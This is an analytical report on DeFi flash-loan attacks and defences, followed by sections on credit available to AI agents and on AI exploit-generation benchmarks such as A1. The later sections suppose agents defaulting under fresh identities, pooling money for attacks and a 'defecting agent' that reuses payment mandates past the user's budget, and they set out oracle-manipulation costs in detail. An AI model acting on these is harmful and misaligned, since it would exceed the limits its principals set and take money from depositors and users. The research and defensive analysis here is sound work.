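Many security researchers blame the faulty protocol instead of the loan. Qin and colleagues, quoted in the 2023 blog post *Flash Loans*, call flash loans "merely a mechanism that accelerates these attacks", although they add that the loans "democratize the attack". The security company Hacken takes the same view of the 2025 attack on the exchange Bunni, which lost $8.4 million. Bunni's pools rounded some amounts incorrectly. The flash loan gave the attacker enough money to profit from that error, but it would have been useless if Bunni had fixed the rounding.

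This argument shows that an attack needs a flaw, but an attack can also need a loan. The Block (2021) reported that flash loans tended to make the damage worse and gave attackers more reason to look for bugs. Saggers and colleagues add that the loans raise the cost of protecting a protocol because they allow many low-risk ways to attack it.

How much difference the loan makes depends on whether someone with enough money would have found the flaw before the protocol fixed it. Suppose people discover a particular flaw at an average rate of one a year, and the protocol replaces the faulty code after a year. If everyone who discovers the flaw can attack and chooses to, the chance of an attack is

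1 − *e*⁻¹ = 63%

If only a share *s* of potential attackers have the money, the chance of an attack is 1 − *e*⁻ˢ. When half of them can afford it, the chance falls to 39%, and flash loans mostly change who carries out an attack that was already fairly likely. When one in a hundred can, the chance falls to 1%, and flash loans cause nearly all the expected loss.

Among the cases in the table, the flash loan seems much more likely to have made a difference in the Beanstalk and Makina attacks than in the first bZx attack. The best version of the bZx attack needed just over $1 million, which many traders had, so it might well have happened without a loan. The Beanstalk attacker needed at least $366 million to get a two-thirds majority. Makina's attacker used $280 million, though a smaller amount might also have worked. Few people have that much money ready, and those who do have more to lose if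 investigators identify them.

A discoverer without money could look for a rich partner, which would make *s* larger than the share of rich discoverers. But a partner who learns how the attack works could carry it out alone. Makina's attacker lost the whole profit this way to a searcher who only needed to see the attack contract.

The loss at Venus also weakens the claim that a rich attacker can use their own money instead. That attack took months and depended on a position that the attacker could not sell without losing money. An attacker who can fit the whole attack into one transaction risks much less, whether the money is borrowed or their own, because the transaction is atomic. Flash loans extend this protection to attackers with almost no capital.

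Some DeFi founders also saw a benefit in early attacks, according to The Block. If an attacker exploits a flaw when a protocol holds $5 million, the protocol can fix it before it holds ten or twenty times as much. Flash loans might therefore prevent some large losses by causing small ones earlier. The losses at Beanstalk in 2022 and Cetus in 2025 suggest this does not work reliably. New protocols and features keep introducing flaws, and some go unnoticed until a great deal of money is at risk.

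### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful missing figure is the smallest amount of money each attack needed to make a profit. Researchers could find it by replaying the attack on a copy of the blockchain with smaller and smaller loans. Qin and colleagues have already replayed the bZx attacks on such a copy to look for the most profitable amounts. Attacks of $10 million or more caused over 88% of the losses in Stieger and Hall's data, so researchers could replay only those and still cover most of the losses. If most of these attacks would still have been profitable with $1 million, flash loans probably affected who could attack more than how much was lost. The loans probably caused much of the loss if most attacks needed $100 million or more.

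Researchers would also need to know how long each flaw had existed and who already knew about it. Auditors reported the weakness at Venus in 2023, but the developers dismissed it as having "no negative side effects". Even without flash loans, someone with enough money is likely to exploit a flaw eventually if it stays open for years and many people know about it. But when an attacker finds a flaw within days of its appearance, the developers might have had time to fix it if flash loans had not been available.

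A third approach is to compare the same code on blockchains with and without flash loans. According to BTC-ECHO, transactions on the XRP Ledger are atomic but cannot contain the nested contract calls that a flash loan requires. Comparing that ledger with Ethereum would be unfair, because the XRP Ledger has far less DeFi to attack. A better test would follow identical protocols on several blockchains as flash lenders opened on each at different times. It would have to account for the value held in each protocol, because lenders tend to arrive when a blockchain has attracted more money, which also attracts thieves.

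## Defences that make an attacker hold capital over time

A flash loan lasts for only one transaction, so if a protocol requires a price, a deposit or a block of votes to last longer, an attacker needs their own capital or ordinary credit. After the bZx attacks, Qin and colleagues suggested several such rules, including delaying votes and price oracles, or refusing coins that an address did not hold in the previous block. They warned that none was foolproof and that the rules would hamper normal use.

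Holding capital briefly costs little for an attacker who already has it. The Beanstalk attacker needed at least $366 million to win the vote and gained $76 million. At 5% a year, interest on $366 million is about $7 for one 12-second Ethereum block, $50,000 for a day and $351,000 for a week. These defences therefore work mainly by excluding attackers who can't get the money and by exposing the others to price changes during the holding period.

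### Averaging the price over time

A time-weighted average price, or TWAP, replaces a pool's current price with its average over a period. The pool's contract keeps a running total of the price multiplied by the time it lasted. If the total is *C*₀ at time *t*₀ and *C*₁ at time *t*₁, the average, as *ACon²* (2022) gives it, is

(*C*₁ − *C*₀)/(*t*₁ − *t*₀)

Uniswap v2, an exchange, records the price at the end of each block, according to ChainSecurity's *Why is Oracle Manipulation after the Merge so cheap?* (2022). An attacker who distorts and exploits a price in a single transaction therefore finishes before that price can enter an average of the recorded prices. The second bZx attacker distorted the price of sUSD and borrowed against it in the same transaction, so an average over earlier blocks would have valued the collateral correctly.

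*A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) simulated a sudden push of this kind. The pool's price fell to 888.89 USDC per ETH, while the average stayed close to the fair price. The tested defence also included a circuit breaker, which suspends the oracle when the pool's price and the average differ too much. The simulation does not cover an attacker who can keep the price wrong for longer.

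To move the average, an attacker has to leave the price distorted at the end of a block, when others can trade against it. In the earlier example of a pool with a $10 million reserve, doubling the price costs about $25,000 in fees if the attacker reverses the trade immediately, but $1.21 million if arbitrageurs bring the price back first.

Keeping the price doubled for 100 blocks means paying the $1.21 million 100 times, or $121 million. ChainSecurity describes how an attacker can double a 100-block average more cheaply by raising the price 101-fold in one block and leaving it alone in the other 99. In the same pool, the attacker needs $90.5 million and loses $81.5 million of it. This is cheaper because the cost of each further increase in a pool's price starts to fall once the price has tripled. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* (Müller, Moumeni and Messaoudi, 2026) shows this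 for averages across several pools, and the same mathematics applies to averages across blocks. A flash loan can't supply the $90.5 million, because the money has to stay in the pool until the next block.

A longer averaging period makes a price more expensive to manipulate but also makes it lag further behind the market, as *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) points out. If a token crashes, its average price stays above the market price for a while, and people can borrow too much against the token without manipulating its price.

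Averaging also gives little protection to a token with very shallow markets, because its price is cheap to move. Chaos Labs lists the October 2022 attack on the lending protocol Moola Market as a real example of this manipulation. The attacker started with 243,000 CELO, the currency of the Celo blockchain, used 60,000 of it to borrow 1.8 million of the protocol's MOO tokens, and then used the MOO as collateral for further loans.

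### Controlling consecutive blocks

The attacker loses the $81.5 million only if arbitrageurs get the first trade in the next block. An attacker who controls both blocks can raise the price at the end of one and reverse the trade at the start of the next. They still need $90.5 million for 12 seconds, but they get it back and pay only a few hundred thousand dollars in fees.

ChainSecurity bases its account on *TWAP Oracle Attacks: Easier Done than Said?* by Mackinga, Nadahalli and Wattenhofer (2022), and considers how Ethereum's change to proof of stake in September 2022 would affect the attack. Since that change, Ethereum has chosen each block's proposer at random from validators who deposit ETH as a stake, and it announces the choice up to 12.8 minutes ahead. A validator with a share *p* of the stake waits on average

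(*p*⁻² − 1)/(1 − *p*)

blocks for two in a row. With 0.15% of the stake, which cost about $35 million in August 2022, the wait is 62 days. The validator earns the normal staking rewards in the meantime. Total stake is now roughly $80 billion, according to Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, so the same share would cost about $120 million.

Uniswap v3's average price is much harder to manipulate in a single block because it is a geometric mean, in which one extreme price counts for less. In *Uniswap v3 TWAP Oracles in Proof of Stake* (2022), Adams, Wan and Zinsmeister, who worked for the company behind Uniswap, calculated what it would take to raise a 30-minute average by 20%. A validator with two blocks in a row would have to multiply the price by more than 700 billion, which would have taken about $710 billion in the main USDC/ETH pool. With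 three blocks in a row, the distorted price counts twice, and the attacker would need $978 million.

A validator with 0.15% of the stake would wait about 113 years for three blocks in a row. One with 1% would get them about once every five months, and one with 10% would get them 181 times a month. Adams and colleagues argue that validators this large would not risk their reputation. That is plausible for well-known companies, but it means the price is reliable only if they choose not to manipulate it. The estimates also cover the most heavily traded pools, and two separate pairs of blocks within the same half hour can have the same effect as three in a row. *TWAP oracle extension to mitigate the risk of oracle manipulation under PoS* reports that the lending protocol Euler moved several markets from time-weighted prices to Chainlink, which publishes prices on blockchains.

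An attacker may not need any stake to control two blocks in a row, because a builder can try to buy them. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of how Ethereum produces blocks, reports that over 90% come through MEV-Boost, an auction in which specialised builders bid for a proposer to use their block. Jensen, von Wachter and Ross (2023), in *WIP*, found that the same builder produced two consecutive blocks 514 times a day on average between September 2022 and January 2023. The median payment was 0.046 ETH for a single block and 0.049 ETH for each block in a run of three. They took the higher payment as a sign that builders wanted consecutive blocks, but called the results preliminary and identified no manipulation.

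Stichler (2025), in *Does multi-block MEV exist?*, examined about 4.3 million slots up to May 2024 and found fewer runs of consecutive blocks by the same builder than chance would predict, and no sign of deliberate strategies that depended on such runs. By contrast, Jensen and colleagues had counted 853 runs of five blocks where their simulation predicted 281. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the market shares each study used. Stichler used each builder's daily share, while Jensen and colleagues used one share for the whole period. A builder that dominates for a month and then fades will have more long runs than its average share suggests. Stichler also found more long runs than predicted when the simulation used monthly shares.

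Stichler's explanation for the lack of such strategies is convincing. A builder who distorts a price in one block may lose the auction for the next, and a competitor can then take the money. But the study looked for a regular pattern in public payments, so it could have missed a single attack or a private agreement between a builder and a proposer.

Validators can also influence who proposes future blocks. A validator that controls the last *k* slots of an epoch (32 slots) can choose among 2ᵏ random outcomes by skipping some of those slots. Alpturer and colleagues calculate that a validator with 10% of the stake can raise its share of proposed blocks to only 10.19% this way. In a model that pays a large, illustrative bonus for five blocks in a row, the same validator earns about 1.9% more than an honest one. The paper describes systematic profits from consecutive blocks as weak on Ethereum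 today.

Adams and colleagues suggest limiting how far the recorded price can change in one block. With a limit of about 2.5 times, a validator would need to distort 30 blocks to raise the 30-minute average by 20%. A validator with 30% of the stake would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of getting that many in half an hour. However, the limit also makes the average adjust more slowly to real price changes.

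Another suggested defence is to use a median price, which ignores even an enormous distortion unless it lasts for half the period. A reply to *Median prices as alternative to TWAP*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, objects that a median is 50% cheaper to manipulate over many blocks. Raising every price in the period by 20% moves both the time-weighted average and the median by 20%, but the median moves just as far if only half of the blocks change. A median therefore protects better against an attacker who can distort the price for only two or three blocks, but worse against one who can afford to keep trading.

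### Snapshots, waiting periods and timelocks

A vote snapshot counts the tokens each address held at an earlier block, like a company's record date. At Beanstalk, the attacker had only about $223,000 of deposits when they filed the proposal. If the contract had counted votes as of that block, the flash loan a day later would have added no votes. To win, the attacker would have had to hold the $366 million at the end of the block in which they filed. An ordinary DeFi loan of that size with a 150% collateral minimum would have required $549 million of collateral.

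But the attacker would have needed that money for only one block. A proposer who chooses when to file also chooses when the snapshot is taken, and can borrow votes for that moment, as Laxey did at British Land. A snapshot also prevents opponents from buying more votes once they notice the proposal.

A voting delay gives people time to read a proposal before it can pass, but it does not by itself require the attacker to hold capital. Beanstalk had a 24-hour wait, and the attacker borrowed the votes after it ended. The founders saw the proposals during the wait but misunderstood them.

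A timelock is a compulsory delay between a proposal's approval and its execution. If Beanstalk had used one, the attacker could still have won the vote with a flash loan, provided the contract let them withdraw their deposit in the same transaction. They would then have had to wait for the money, as at MakerDAO. A timelock therefore prevents the theft only if someone uses the delay to cancel the proposal or move the money. Beanstalk's users could have tried to withdraw during the delay, but they could not all have sold their Beans at $1.

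Under a deposit waiting period, tokens carry votes only after their owner has left them deposited for some time. With a week's wait, the Beanstalk attacker would have had to leave more than $366 million in the protocol for seven days. A 10% fall in the deposit's value would have cost them $37 million, far more than the interest on the borrowed money. The deposit would also have been hard to miss, because it would have been twice as large as everyone else's combined.

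Waiting periods don't stop patient buyers, such as the group behind Compound's Proposal 289, or attackers who pay long-term holders for their votes.

### Combining prices from outside markets

An oracle can combine prices from several exchanges, including conventional ones that a flash loan can't reach. Chainlink's *twap vs vwap* describes the company's method, which gives more weight to markets with more trading. Sigma Prime's *oracles and pricing* recommends taking the median of several sources and warns that a feed is only as safe as the markets behind it. In its example, a trader could influence a token's price on the protocol Synthetix by trading in a pool that the feed used.

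Mango averaged the prices on three exchanges, and Eisenberg moved all three with his own money. Using the median instead would not have protected Mango. If the three prices peaked together, their median was $0.45, and at that price his futures position would still have shown a profit of $201 million, well above the $114 million Mango had available to lend.

A 30-minute average might not have stopped him either. Eisenberg bought for about 20 minutes, starting from a price of about $0.04. If the price had reached $0.54 immediately, the average would have been $0.37 by the end, and he needed it to be only about $0.26 to borrow everything. The price actually rose more gradually, so he would probably have had to support it for longer, which would have cost more and given other MNGO holders more time to sell to him.

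Some oracles ignore any source that differs too much from the median. At Mango, this would have removed the highest and lowest prices and left $0.45. Stopping new loans whenever the sources disagree would have worked better, because the highest price was seven times the lowest. But it would also let anyone who can move one thin market interrupt lending for everybody.

Müller and colleagues find that an oracle's resistance to manipulation depends mainly on the total depth of its markets, and much less on how it combines their prices. The markets for MNGO were far too shallow for a futures position as large as Eisenberg's. Limiting the size of that position would have protected Mango better than averaging the prices differently.

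### Banning flash loans

A protocol cannot easily refuse trades funded by flash loans, because borrowed tokens look the same as any others once they reach the borrower's contract. Qin and colleagues' previous-block rule avoids this problem by rejecting all newly arrived tokens. It would also block ordinary users who try to trade tokens as soon as they receive them, or who exchange one token for another and immediately deposit the result.

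A protocol can instead refuse calls from contracts, since a flash loan borrower must act through one. That excludes many legitimate users, including organisations that keep their money in a wallet contract requiring several signatures. It also prevents other protocols from building on this one.

A general ban would remove the arbitrage that makes up over three quarters of flash loans in Mandin's data, as well as many liquidations. Poorer traders would lose the most, since richer ones could use their own money. Small borrowers would also find it harder to change their collateral. In an example from Qin and colleagues, someone with a debt of 20 Dai used a flash loan to replace ETH collateral with another token. Without the loan, they would first have needed 20 Dai to repay the debt.

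Besides stopping attacks, the ban would make it harder for traders to use flash loans to trade with themselves and make a market look busier than it is. Qin and colleagues estimated that raising the daily volume of one Uniswap market by 50% in this way would have cost about $1,298 in March 2020.

An attacker with enough money can avoid any of these bans by splitting the attack into several transactions, for example by distorting a price in the first and borrowing against the mispriced asset in the second. Other people can trade in between, unless the attacker has an arrangement with the builder who orders the block. A ban therefore makes the attacker supply the full amount and usually accept some risk, but possibly for only a few seconds. Saggers and colleagues mention circuit breakers and delays for certain transactions, but do not propose a ban.

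Qin and colleagues also suggest a narrower rule that no single transaction should cause slippage of more than 100%. In a constant-product pool, that still allows the spot price to quadruple. The rule would have stopped the first bZx attack, in which bZx paid three times the starting price for WBTC. In the second, the slippage on Uniswap was about 62%, so the attacker could have made the same trade.

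The table compares what each defence requires from an attacker. None would have helped much at Bonzo, where the attacker needed only a few dollars.

| Defence | What the attacker must hold | For how long | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-weighted price | The money used to move the price | At least until the next block | Control of consecutive blocks; very thin markets |
| Vote snapshot | Enough votes to win | The end of one block | Votes borrowed for that block; paid voters |
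| Voting delay alone | Nothing extra | – | Votes borrowed after the delay, as at Beanstalk |
| Timelock alone | Nothing extra if the votes can be returned at once | – | Nobody notices the proposal or can stop it |
| Deposit waiting period | Enough votes to win, with their price risk | The whole waiting period | Patient buyers; paid long-term holders |
| Prices from several outside markets | Money on several exchanges | Until the loan is paid out | Tokens with thin markets everywhere, as at Mango |
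| Ban on flash loans or contract calls | The full amount the attack needs | From one transaction to the next | Attackers with their own money; attacks that need very little |

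## Credit and leverage open to AI agents

Most of the defences above require an attacker to hold money for longer than one transaction. An AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out its own actions, must own that money or borrow it. Some lenders check only the collateral, while others ask which person or company will repay the loan. A few new companies lend based on the agent's own record.

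### Contracts that don't check the borrower

An agent can use a blockchain once it has some money for gas and a private key, a secret number that authorises transactions from an account. Software can generate a key instantly without applying to anyone. Smart contracts process the agent's transactions like any other user's, since a signature doesn't show whether a person or a program made it.

An agent needs only a private key and enough money for gas to take out a flash loan, so one with $10 can borrow as much as one with $10,000. Mandin describes flash loan users as highly sophisticated, so an agent is more likely to lack skill than credit.

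An ordinary DeFi loan lasts longer than a flash loan, but the collateral limits its size. Product Hunt's *Agent Credit* (2026) advertises a tool, launched in February, as "the first credit line for agents". The tool lets an agent borrow and repay through Aave, but "credit line" overstates what it offers, because Aave still requires collateral from the agent or another user.

Perpetual futures on a blockchain give an agent much more exposure for the same money. Under the 40x limit that Hyperliquid set for bitcoin in March 2025, an agent with $10,000 could hold a $400,000 position.

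NOFX, an open-source program that connects AI models to exchanges, needs only the private key of an Ethereum account to trade on Hyperliquid, so an agent can get leverage there by itself. To trade on Binance, NOFX needs credentials from an account that a customer has already opened there, so an agent needs somebody else's account.

### Cards and payment mandates

A payment card gives an agent credit only if the cardholder already has some. Visa Intelligent Commerce, Visa's scheme for agents, works with existing credit, debit and prepaid cards. According to Visa's developer documentation, the consumer adds a card, proves their identity to the card's issuer if asked, and normally registers a passkey, a login credential tied to their device. The agent's provider then receives a token that stands in for the card number. Visa ties the token to one agent, which can use it only to make purchases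 for that user.

When an agent buys something with a credit card, the issuing bank lends the money to the cardholder. With a debit or prepaid card, the agent spends the cardholder's own money. The card's unused credit or balance limits how much the agent can spend in total, and the cardholder can set a lower limit for each purchase. In an example from Visa's *Security and Trust*, the consumer asks for a pair of shoes that costs no more than $100, and the network checks the agent's purchase against that instruction.

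Mastercard's Agent Pay scheme also relies on tokens and on limits that the cardholder sets. The company assumes that an agent always acts for someone with money of their own. Even in payments between machines, Mastercard writes, "a consumer or business is always delegating spending authority to a system".

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It is an open standard for proving what a user has allowed an agent to buy, and it does not lend money. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes how an agent can shop while its user is away:

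1. The user signs an open mandate, which can set a budget and list acceptable payment methods, items and merchants.
2. The agent puts together an order and signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase.
3. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment credentials check the order against the user's limits before anyone pays.

According to AP2's list of roles, the payment network and the card issuer provide the credentials to the human user, so the agent has no credit account of its own. A sample mandate in the documentation expires after an hour.

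AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent as a potential attacker. It forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the first attempt failed. Without this rule, an agent with a $1,000 budget for concert tickets could spend $1,000 at each of ten merchants. But a defecting agent would ignore the rule, so the budget is only safe if the company that supplies the payment credentials refuses the second request. Otherwise, the agent is limited only by the credit or balance on the user's card.

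*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article by the law firm FBT Gibbons, describes a narrower arrangement from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe. Their token works only for one merchant and one shopping cart's total, which leaves an agent almost nothing to redirect.

### Exchange accounts and wallets with limits

A person can also let an agent trade through their account at a conventional exchange. If the exchange offers margin trading, the agent gets leverage, but the exchange is lending to the customer. The agent can control at most the customer's deposit multiplied by the exchange's maximum leverage, or less if the customer restricts it further. If the trade fails, the customer loses the margin and may owe more, depending on the account's terms.

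Agents can also pay directly from a wallet. Under x402, a payment standard from the exchange Coinbase, a website answers an agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a stablecoin payment to get the service. The agent borrows nothing, so it can spend only what the wallet holds. Payments are final because x402 has no equivalent of the chargebacks that let cardholders recover money. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that Google has linked AP2 to x402, so users can also attach a signed budget to these payments.

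The wallet's owner may set a lower limit. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* describes x402 payments made through Amazon's service for running agents, which enforces a spending limit for each session. Before each payment, a program from the company t54 scores the seller and blocks the payment if the score is too low. The AI model can't override the block, because ordinary code enforces it.

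A limit on spending does not necessarily limit borrowing. Suppose an owner allows an agent to spend $50 a day from a wallet that can call any contract. The agent can spend a few cents on gas to run a contract that flash-borrows $10 million, trades with it and returns it. The $10 million never passes through the wallet, so the $50 limit doesn't apply to it. The owner has to restrict which contracts the wallet can call as well as how much it can pay.

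An agent that can make only x402 payments is easier to contain, because each payment just transfers stablecoins to a seller. The owner still has to consider what the sellers offer. Yield.xyz (2026) advertises that any agent that can hold a wallet can use x402 to access more than 3,300 on-chain products that pay a return. These products invest the agent's money rather than lend to it, but a seller could offer loans the same way.

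### Loans based on an agent's record

Some companies now offer AI agents credit without upfront collateral. Most information about this credit comes from the companies' marketing, and figures for loan limits and defaults are scarce.

The Paypers' *Bank of Bots emerges from stealth with financial infrastructure for AI agents* describes a loan that an AI agent applied for, signed and received without human involvement at that moment. The agent's human operator had already passed an identity check. Bank of Bots assessed the agent partly on its blockchain payments. The company's credit score takes into account how much an agent has paid, how many different parties it has dealt with, how old its account is and whether it has repaid earlier debts. FF News reports the company's claim that its credit turns every agent into "a leveraged economic actor".

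Other products pay the agent's suppliers instead of giving it cash. According to Playbooks' *claw-credit*, ClawCredit sets an agent's first credit line from an audit of its code and its usage. It then pays sellers that accept x402 and collects from the agent later. It assesses each transaction and offers higher limits to agents that build up a credit history. ClawCash offers a similar service. In a demonstration on HackQuest, a site for programming contests, it pays only sellers on an approved list. SKALE, the blockchain on which ClawCash launched, cites more than $50 million in x402 payments as evidence of demand, but that is not the amount ClawCash has lent.

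Agents may soon be able to borrow larger sums. Natural (2026), a company that builds payment systems for agents, announced in August that an investment firm would lend it up to $100 million for its payment and credit products, which shows that investors expect demand for such services. That amount has to cover all of Natural's customers, so one agent's limit is presumably far lower.

A lender can reduce what an agent gains by defaulting if it pays the agent's suppliers directly. If a $1,000 credit line covers only computing time, the agent can't use the loan to buy tokens and move a price. This restriction works best when the agent has no money of its own, because an agent that would have bought the computing time anyway can now spend its own $1,000 on something else.

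An agent also has a reason to repay if it wants to borrow again. Suppose access to a $1,000 credit line helps an agent earn $50 a month. A default that nets it $1,000 gives it 20 months of honest earnings at once. If it can come back with a new key, it loses only the record attached to the old one.

The lender's risk grows if one owner can create many such agents. If each new identity costs *k* to build up and then gets a credit line of *L*, an owner who defaults on *n* of them gains

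*n*(*L* − *k*)

If *L* is $1,000 and *k* is $200, a hundred identities yield $80,000. Including payment volume and number of trading partners in a credit score doesn't prevent this, because an owner's agents can raise both by paying one another. Account age is harder to fake because it takes time. An identity check on the human operator protects the lender better than any of these measures, because the operator can't easily return under another name.

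### AI models trading with leverage

AI models have already traded leveraged positions with real money. Six models each received $10,000 to trade in live markets without human input in Alpha Arena, a contest run by the research firm Nof1 from 18 October to 3 November 2025, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*.

The models traded cryptocurrency perpetual futures with leverage. According to DYOR's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a copy of Nof1's account of the design, the models received numerical market data and no news. Nof1 instructed them to maximise profit and, to account for risky trading, regularly showed each model its Sharpe ratio, which measures excess return per unit of risk. Nof1 did not expect any of the models to do well.

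ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost $17,702, or 30% of their money. Malik (2025), in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models*, gives matching returns for the two winners. Jiemian puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%. It may have used figures from the contest's website, which ForkLog notes showed worse results than the balances Nof1's founder announced.

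Readers can't tell from the balances how much leverage each model used, because a trader could lose 59% either by holding a 5x position while the price fell about 12% or by making many small losing trades.

The 17-day run showed that models could manage leveraged positions unattended, which is the only ability an agent needs to use this form of credit. The models needed no credit history, but Nof1 had to supply the stake and so bore the losses. A single run of that length can't show which model trades best, and it covered only models from autumn 2025.

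The contest also shows how quickly an agent's wealth can change. DeepSeek was more than $13,000 ahead at one point and finished only $489 ahead. A bond set as a multiple of its wealth would have had to more than double and then shrink again within 17 days.

### Who owes an agent's debts?

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own money, owe a debt or be sued. A lender that wants an enforceable promise has to get it from the agent's principal, the person or company the agent acts for.

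Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for an AI agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction", as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. Visa has since completed live purchases by agents with more than 30 European card issuers and four merchants, and says each purchase was linked to a verified user and an explicit instruction. Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so lawyers have to work out who is responsible from older rules.

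Those rules leave a gap when an agent has permission to spend but buys the wrong thing. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a consumer who asks an agent for a replacement filter and gets the wrong one at double the price. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, a transfer is unauthorised only if the person who initiated it had no authority. Because the consumer had given the agent access, the purchase may count as authorised, and the consumer may lose the usual right to dispute it.

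American Express has voluntarily committed to covering erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network, according to tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026). Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, for the payment processor Worldpay, that elsewhere it remains largely unresolved how merchants, card issuers and agent platforms should share such losses, except in cases of straightforward fraud.

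The first version of AP2 proposed that accountability should fall on a user, merchant or card issuer in the vast majority of cases. It made an exception for losses in which an agent's wrong decision was crucial, such as when a fraudster takes over the agent. The agent couldn't pay, so in practice its provider would have to be accountable. AP2 leaves the binding rules to each payment network. PayPal's description of the protocol omits the exception and ties accountability to users, merchants and issuers.

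An agent's principal can be a company with very little money. If someone puts $10,000 into a company and lets an agent borrow in the company's name, a lender can normally recover only what the company owns. The owner can then lose only the $10,000, much as a futures trader can lose only the margin. Lenders know this and can ask the owner for a personal guarantee.

A lending contract open to everyone doesn't require a person or company to stand behind an AI agent's loan, because it relies on collateral instead of a promise to repay. If the collateral turns out to be worth too little, the pool's depositors bear the loss. They can try to identify whoever ran the agent, but Eisenberg's acquittal of wire fraud shows that identifying the person may not be enough.

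When nobody knows who operates an agent, its victims may have no one to sue. A bond the agent posted in advance could then be the only money they can recover. A bond matters less for agents that borrow through a card, because the card's issuer has already identified someone who owes the debt.

### Combining funds

Several agents can pool their money, and one owner can divide money among several agents. Pooling adds little to a flash loan, since each agent can already borrow everything the lenders have available, but it lets agents borrow more together than any one of them could alone when credit depends on wealth. For example, under a 150% collateral minimum, a hundred agents with $10,000 each could together hold up to $3 million of assets by borrowing repeatedly.

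Pooling also helps when an attack has a minimum cost. The Beanstalk attacker deposited about $223,000 of tokens to qualify to make proposals, and 23 agents with $10,000 each could have pooled that much. At Mango, an attacker needed about $4.6 million in the two futures accounts to borrow everything available. Raising that sum would take 460 such agents, not counting the cost of pushing up the token's price.

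A smart contract can hold the pooled money and divide the proceeds by a fixed rule, so the members don't have to trust one another with it. But a member who learns the plan and can get enough credit could still act alone. Pooling is therefore more useful for an attack that needs a large deposit for several days than for one that a flash loan can fund.

A single rich backer removes the need to coordinate hundreds of agents. On Aave, the backer can let an agent borrow against the backer's collateral, and loses that collateral if the agent doesn't repay. An agent's own wallet is therefore a poor measure of how much it can borrow. An agent with $10,000 might post a bond based on that amount and receive $1 million from a backer the next day.

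Limits on each agent don't always cap how much their owner can borrow in total. If an owner gives ten agents a mandate of $1,000 each on a card with $5,000 of unused credit, the agents can spend at most $5,000 together, because they all draw on the same account. But an on-chain lender identifies borrowers only by address, so it may treat ten agents with one owner as ten separate borrowers.

The table lists the most that each channel offers and who loses money if the borrower doesn't repay.

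| Channel | Maximum size | Duration | Check on the borrower | Who bears default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash loan | What the lending contracts have available, or an issuer's own limit | One transaction | None | Nobody, because the transaction reverses |
| DeFi loan with collateral | Typically 67–83% of the collateral's stated value | Until repayment or liquidation | Collateral only | Borrower loses the collateral; depositors bear any shortfall |
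| On-chain perpetual futures | Margin times maximum leverage | Until closed or liquidated | Margin only | Trader up to the margin, then a shared fund or other traders |
| Margin account at a conventional exchange | Customer's deposit times maximum leverage | Until closed or liquidated | Customer's identity and margin | Customer up to the margin; beyond it, depends on the account's terms |
| Credit card used by an agent | Unused credit, or a lower limit set by the cardholder | Until the card bill is paid | Cardholder's identity and credit | Cardholder owes the debt; issuer loses if they can't pay |
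| Debit card, prepaid card or x402 wallet | Balance, or a lower limit set by the owner | No loan | Cardholder's identity for cards; none for the wallet itself | No loan to default on |
| Unsecured loan to an agent | Set by the lender; little public data | Until the lender's due date | Agent's record, sometimes the operator's identity | Lender, unless the operator is liable |

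## The starting capital given to AI agents in exploit tests

An AI agent with a few dollars for gas can take out a flash loan if it can write the contract that borrows, attacks and repays. Several research groups have tested how well agents attack smart contracts on private blockchains, where nobody loses real money. In the two tests with a stated starting balance, the agents began with at least tens of millions of dollars in simulated tokens, so they had little need to borrow. The headline results therefore don't show how much an agent with little capital could have taken.

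### A1 and SCONE-bench

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) describes A1, a system in which a language model writes an attack, runs it on a copy of a blockchain from an earlier date, and revises it using the result. Gervais and Zhou tested six models on 36 incidents from April 2021 to April 2025. Each attack on Ethereum started with 100,000 ETH and 20 million dollar-pegged stablecoins. Each attack on Binance Smart Chain, a separate blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts, started with 100,000 BNB, the chain's own currency, and 20 million stablecoins. At the prices the paper uses for June 2024, 100,000 ETH was worth about $350 million. Gervais and Zhou chose these balances so that agents could build attacks without flash loans.

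A1 excludes the starting money from revenue. After an attack, it sells any surplus tokens for ETH or BNB, buys back any tokens the attack used up, and records the change in the ETH or BNB balance. Because the sales go through copies of real exchange pools, the result accounts for exit liquidity and is closer to the attacker's net profit than to the victim's loss.

The models found working attacks for 26 of the 36 incidents, worth $9.33 million, of which $8.59 million came from a single contract. The paper's headline success rate of 63% comes from an older dataset called VERITE, where A1 succeeded on 17 of 27 incidents. Real attackers made $51.4 million on those 17 incidents, while A1 made $9.2 million. Gervais and Zhou designed A1 to find exploits rather than maximise revenue, and with balances this large, a lack of capital probably doesn't explain the gap.

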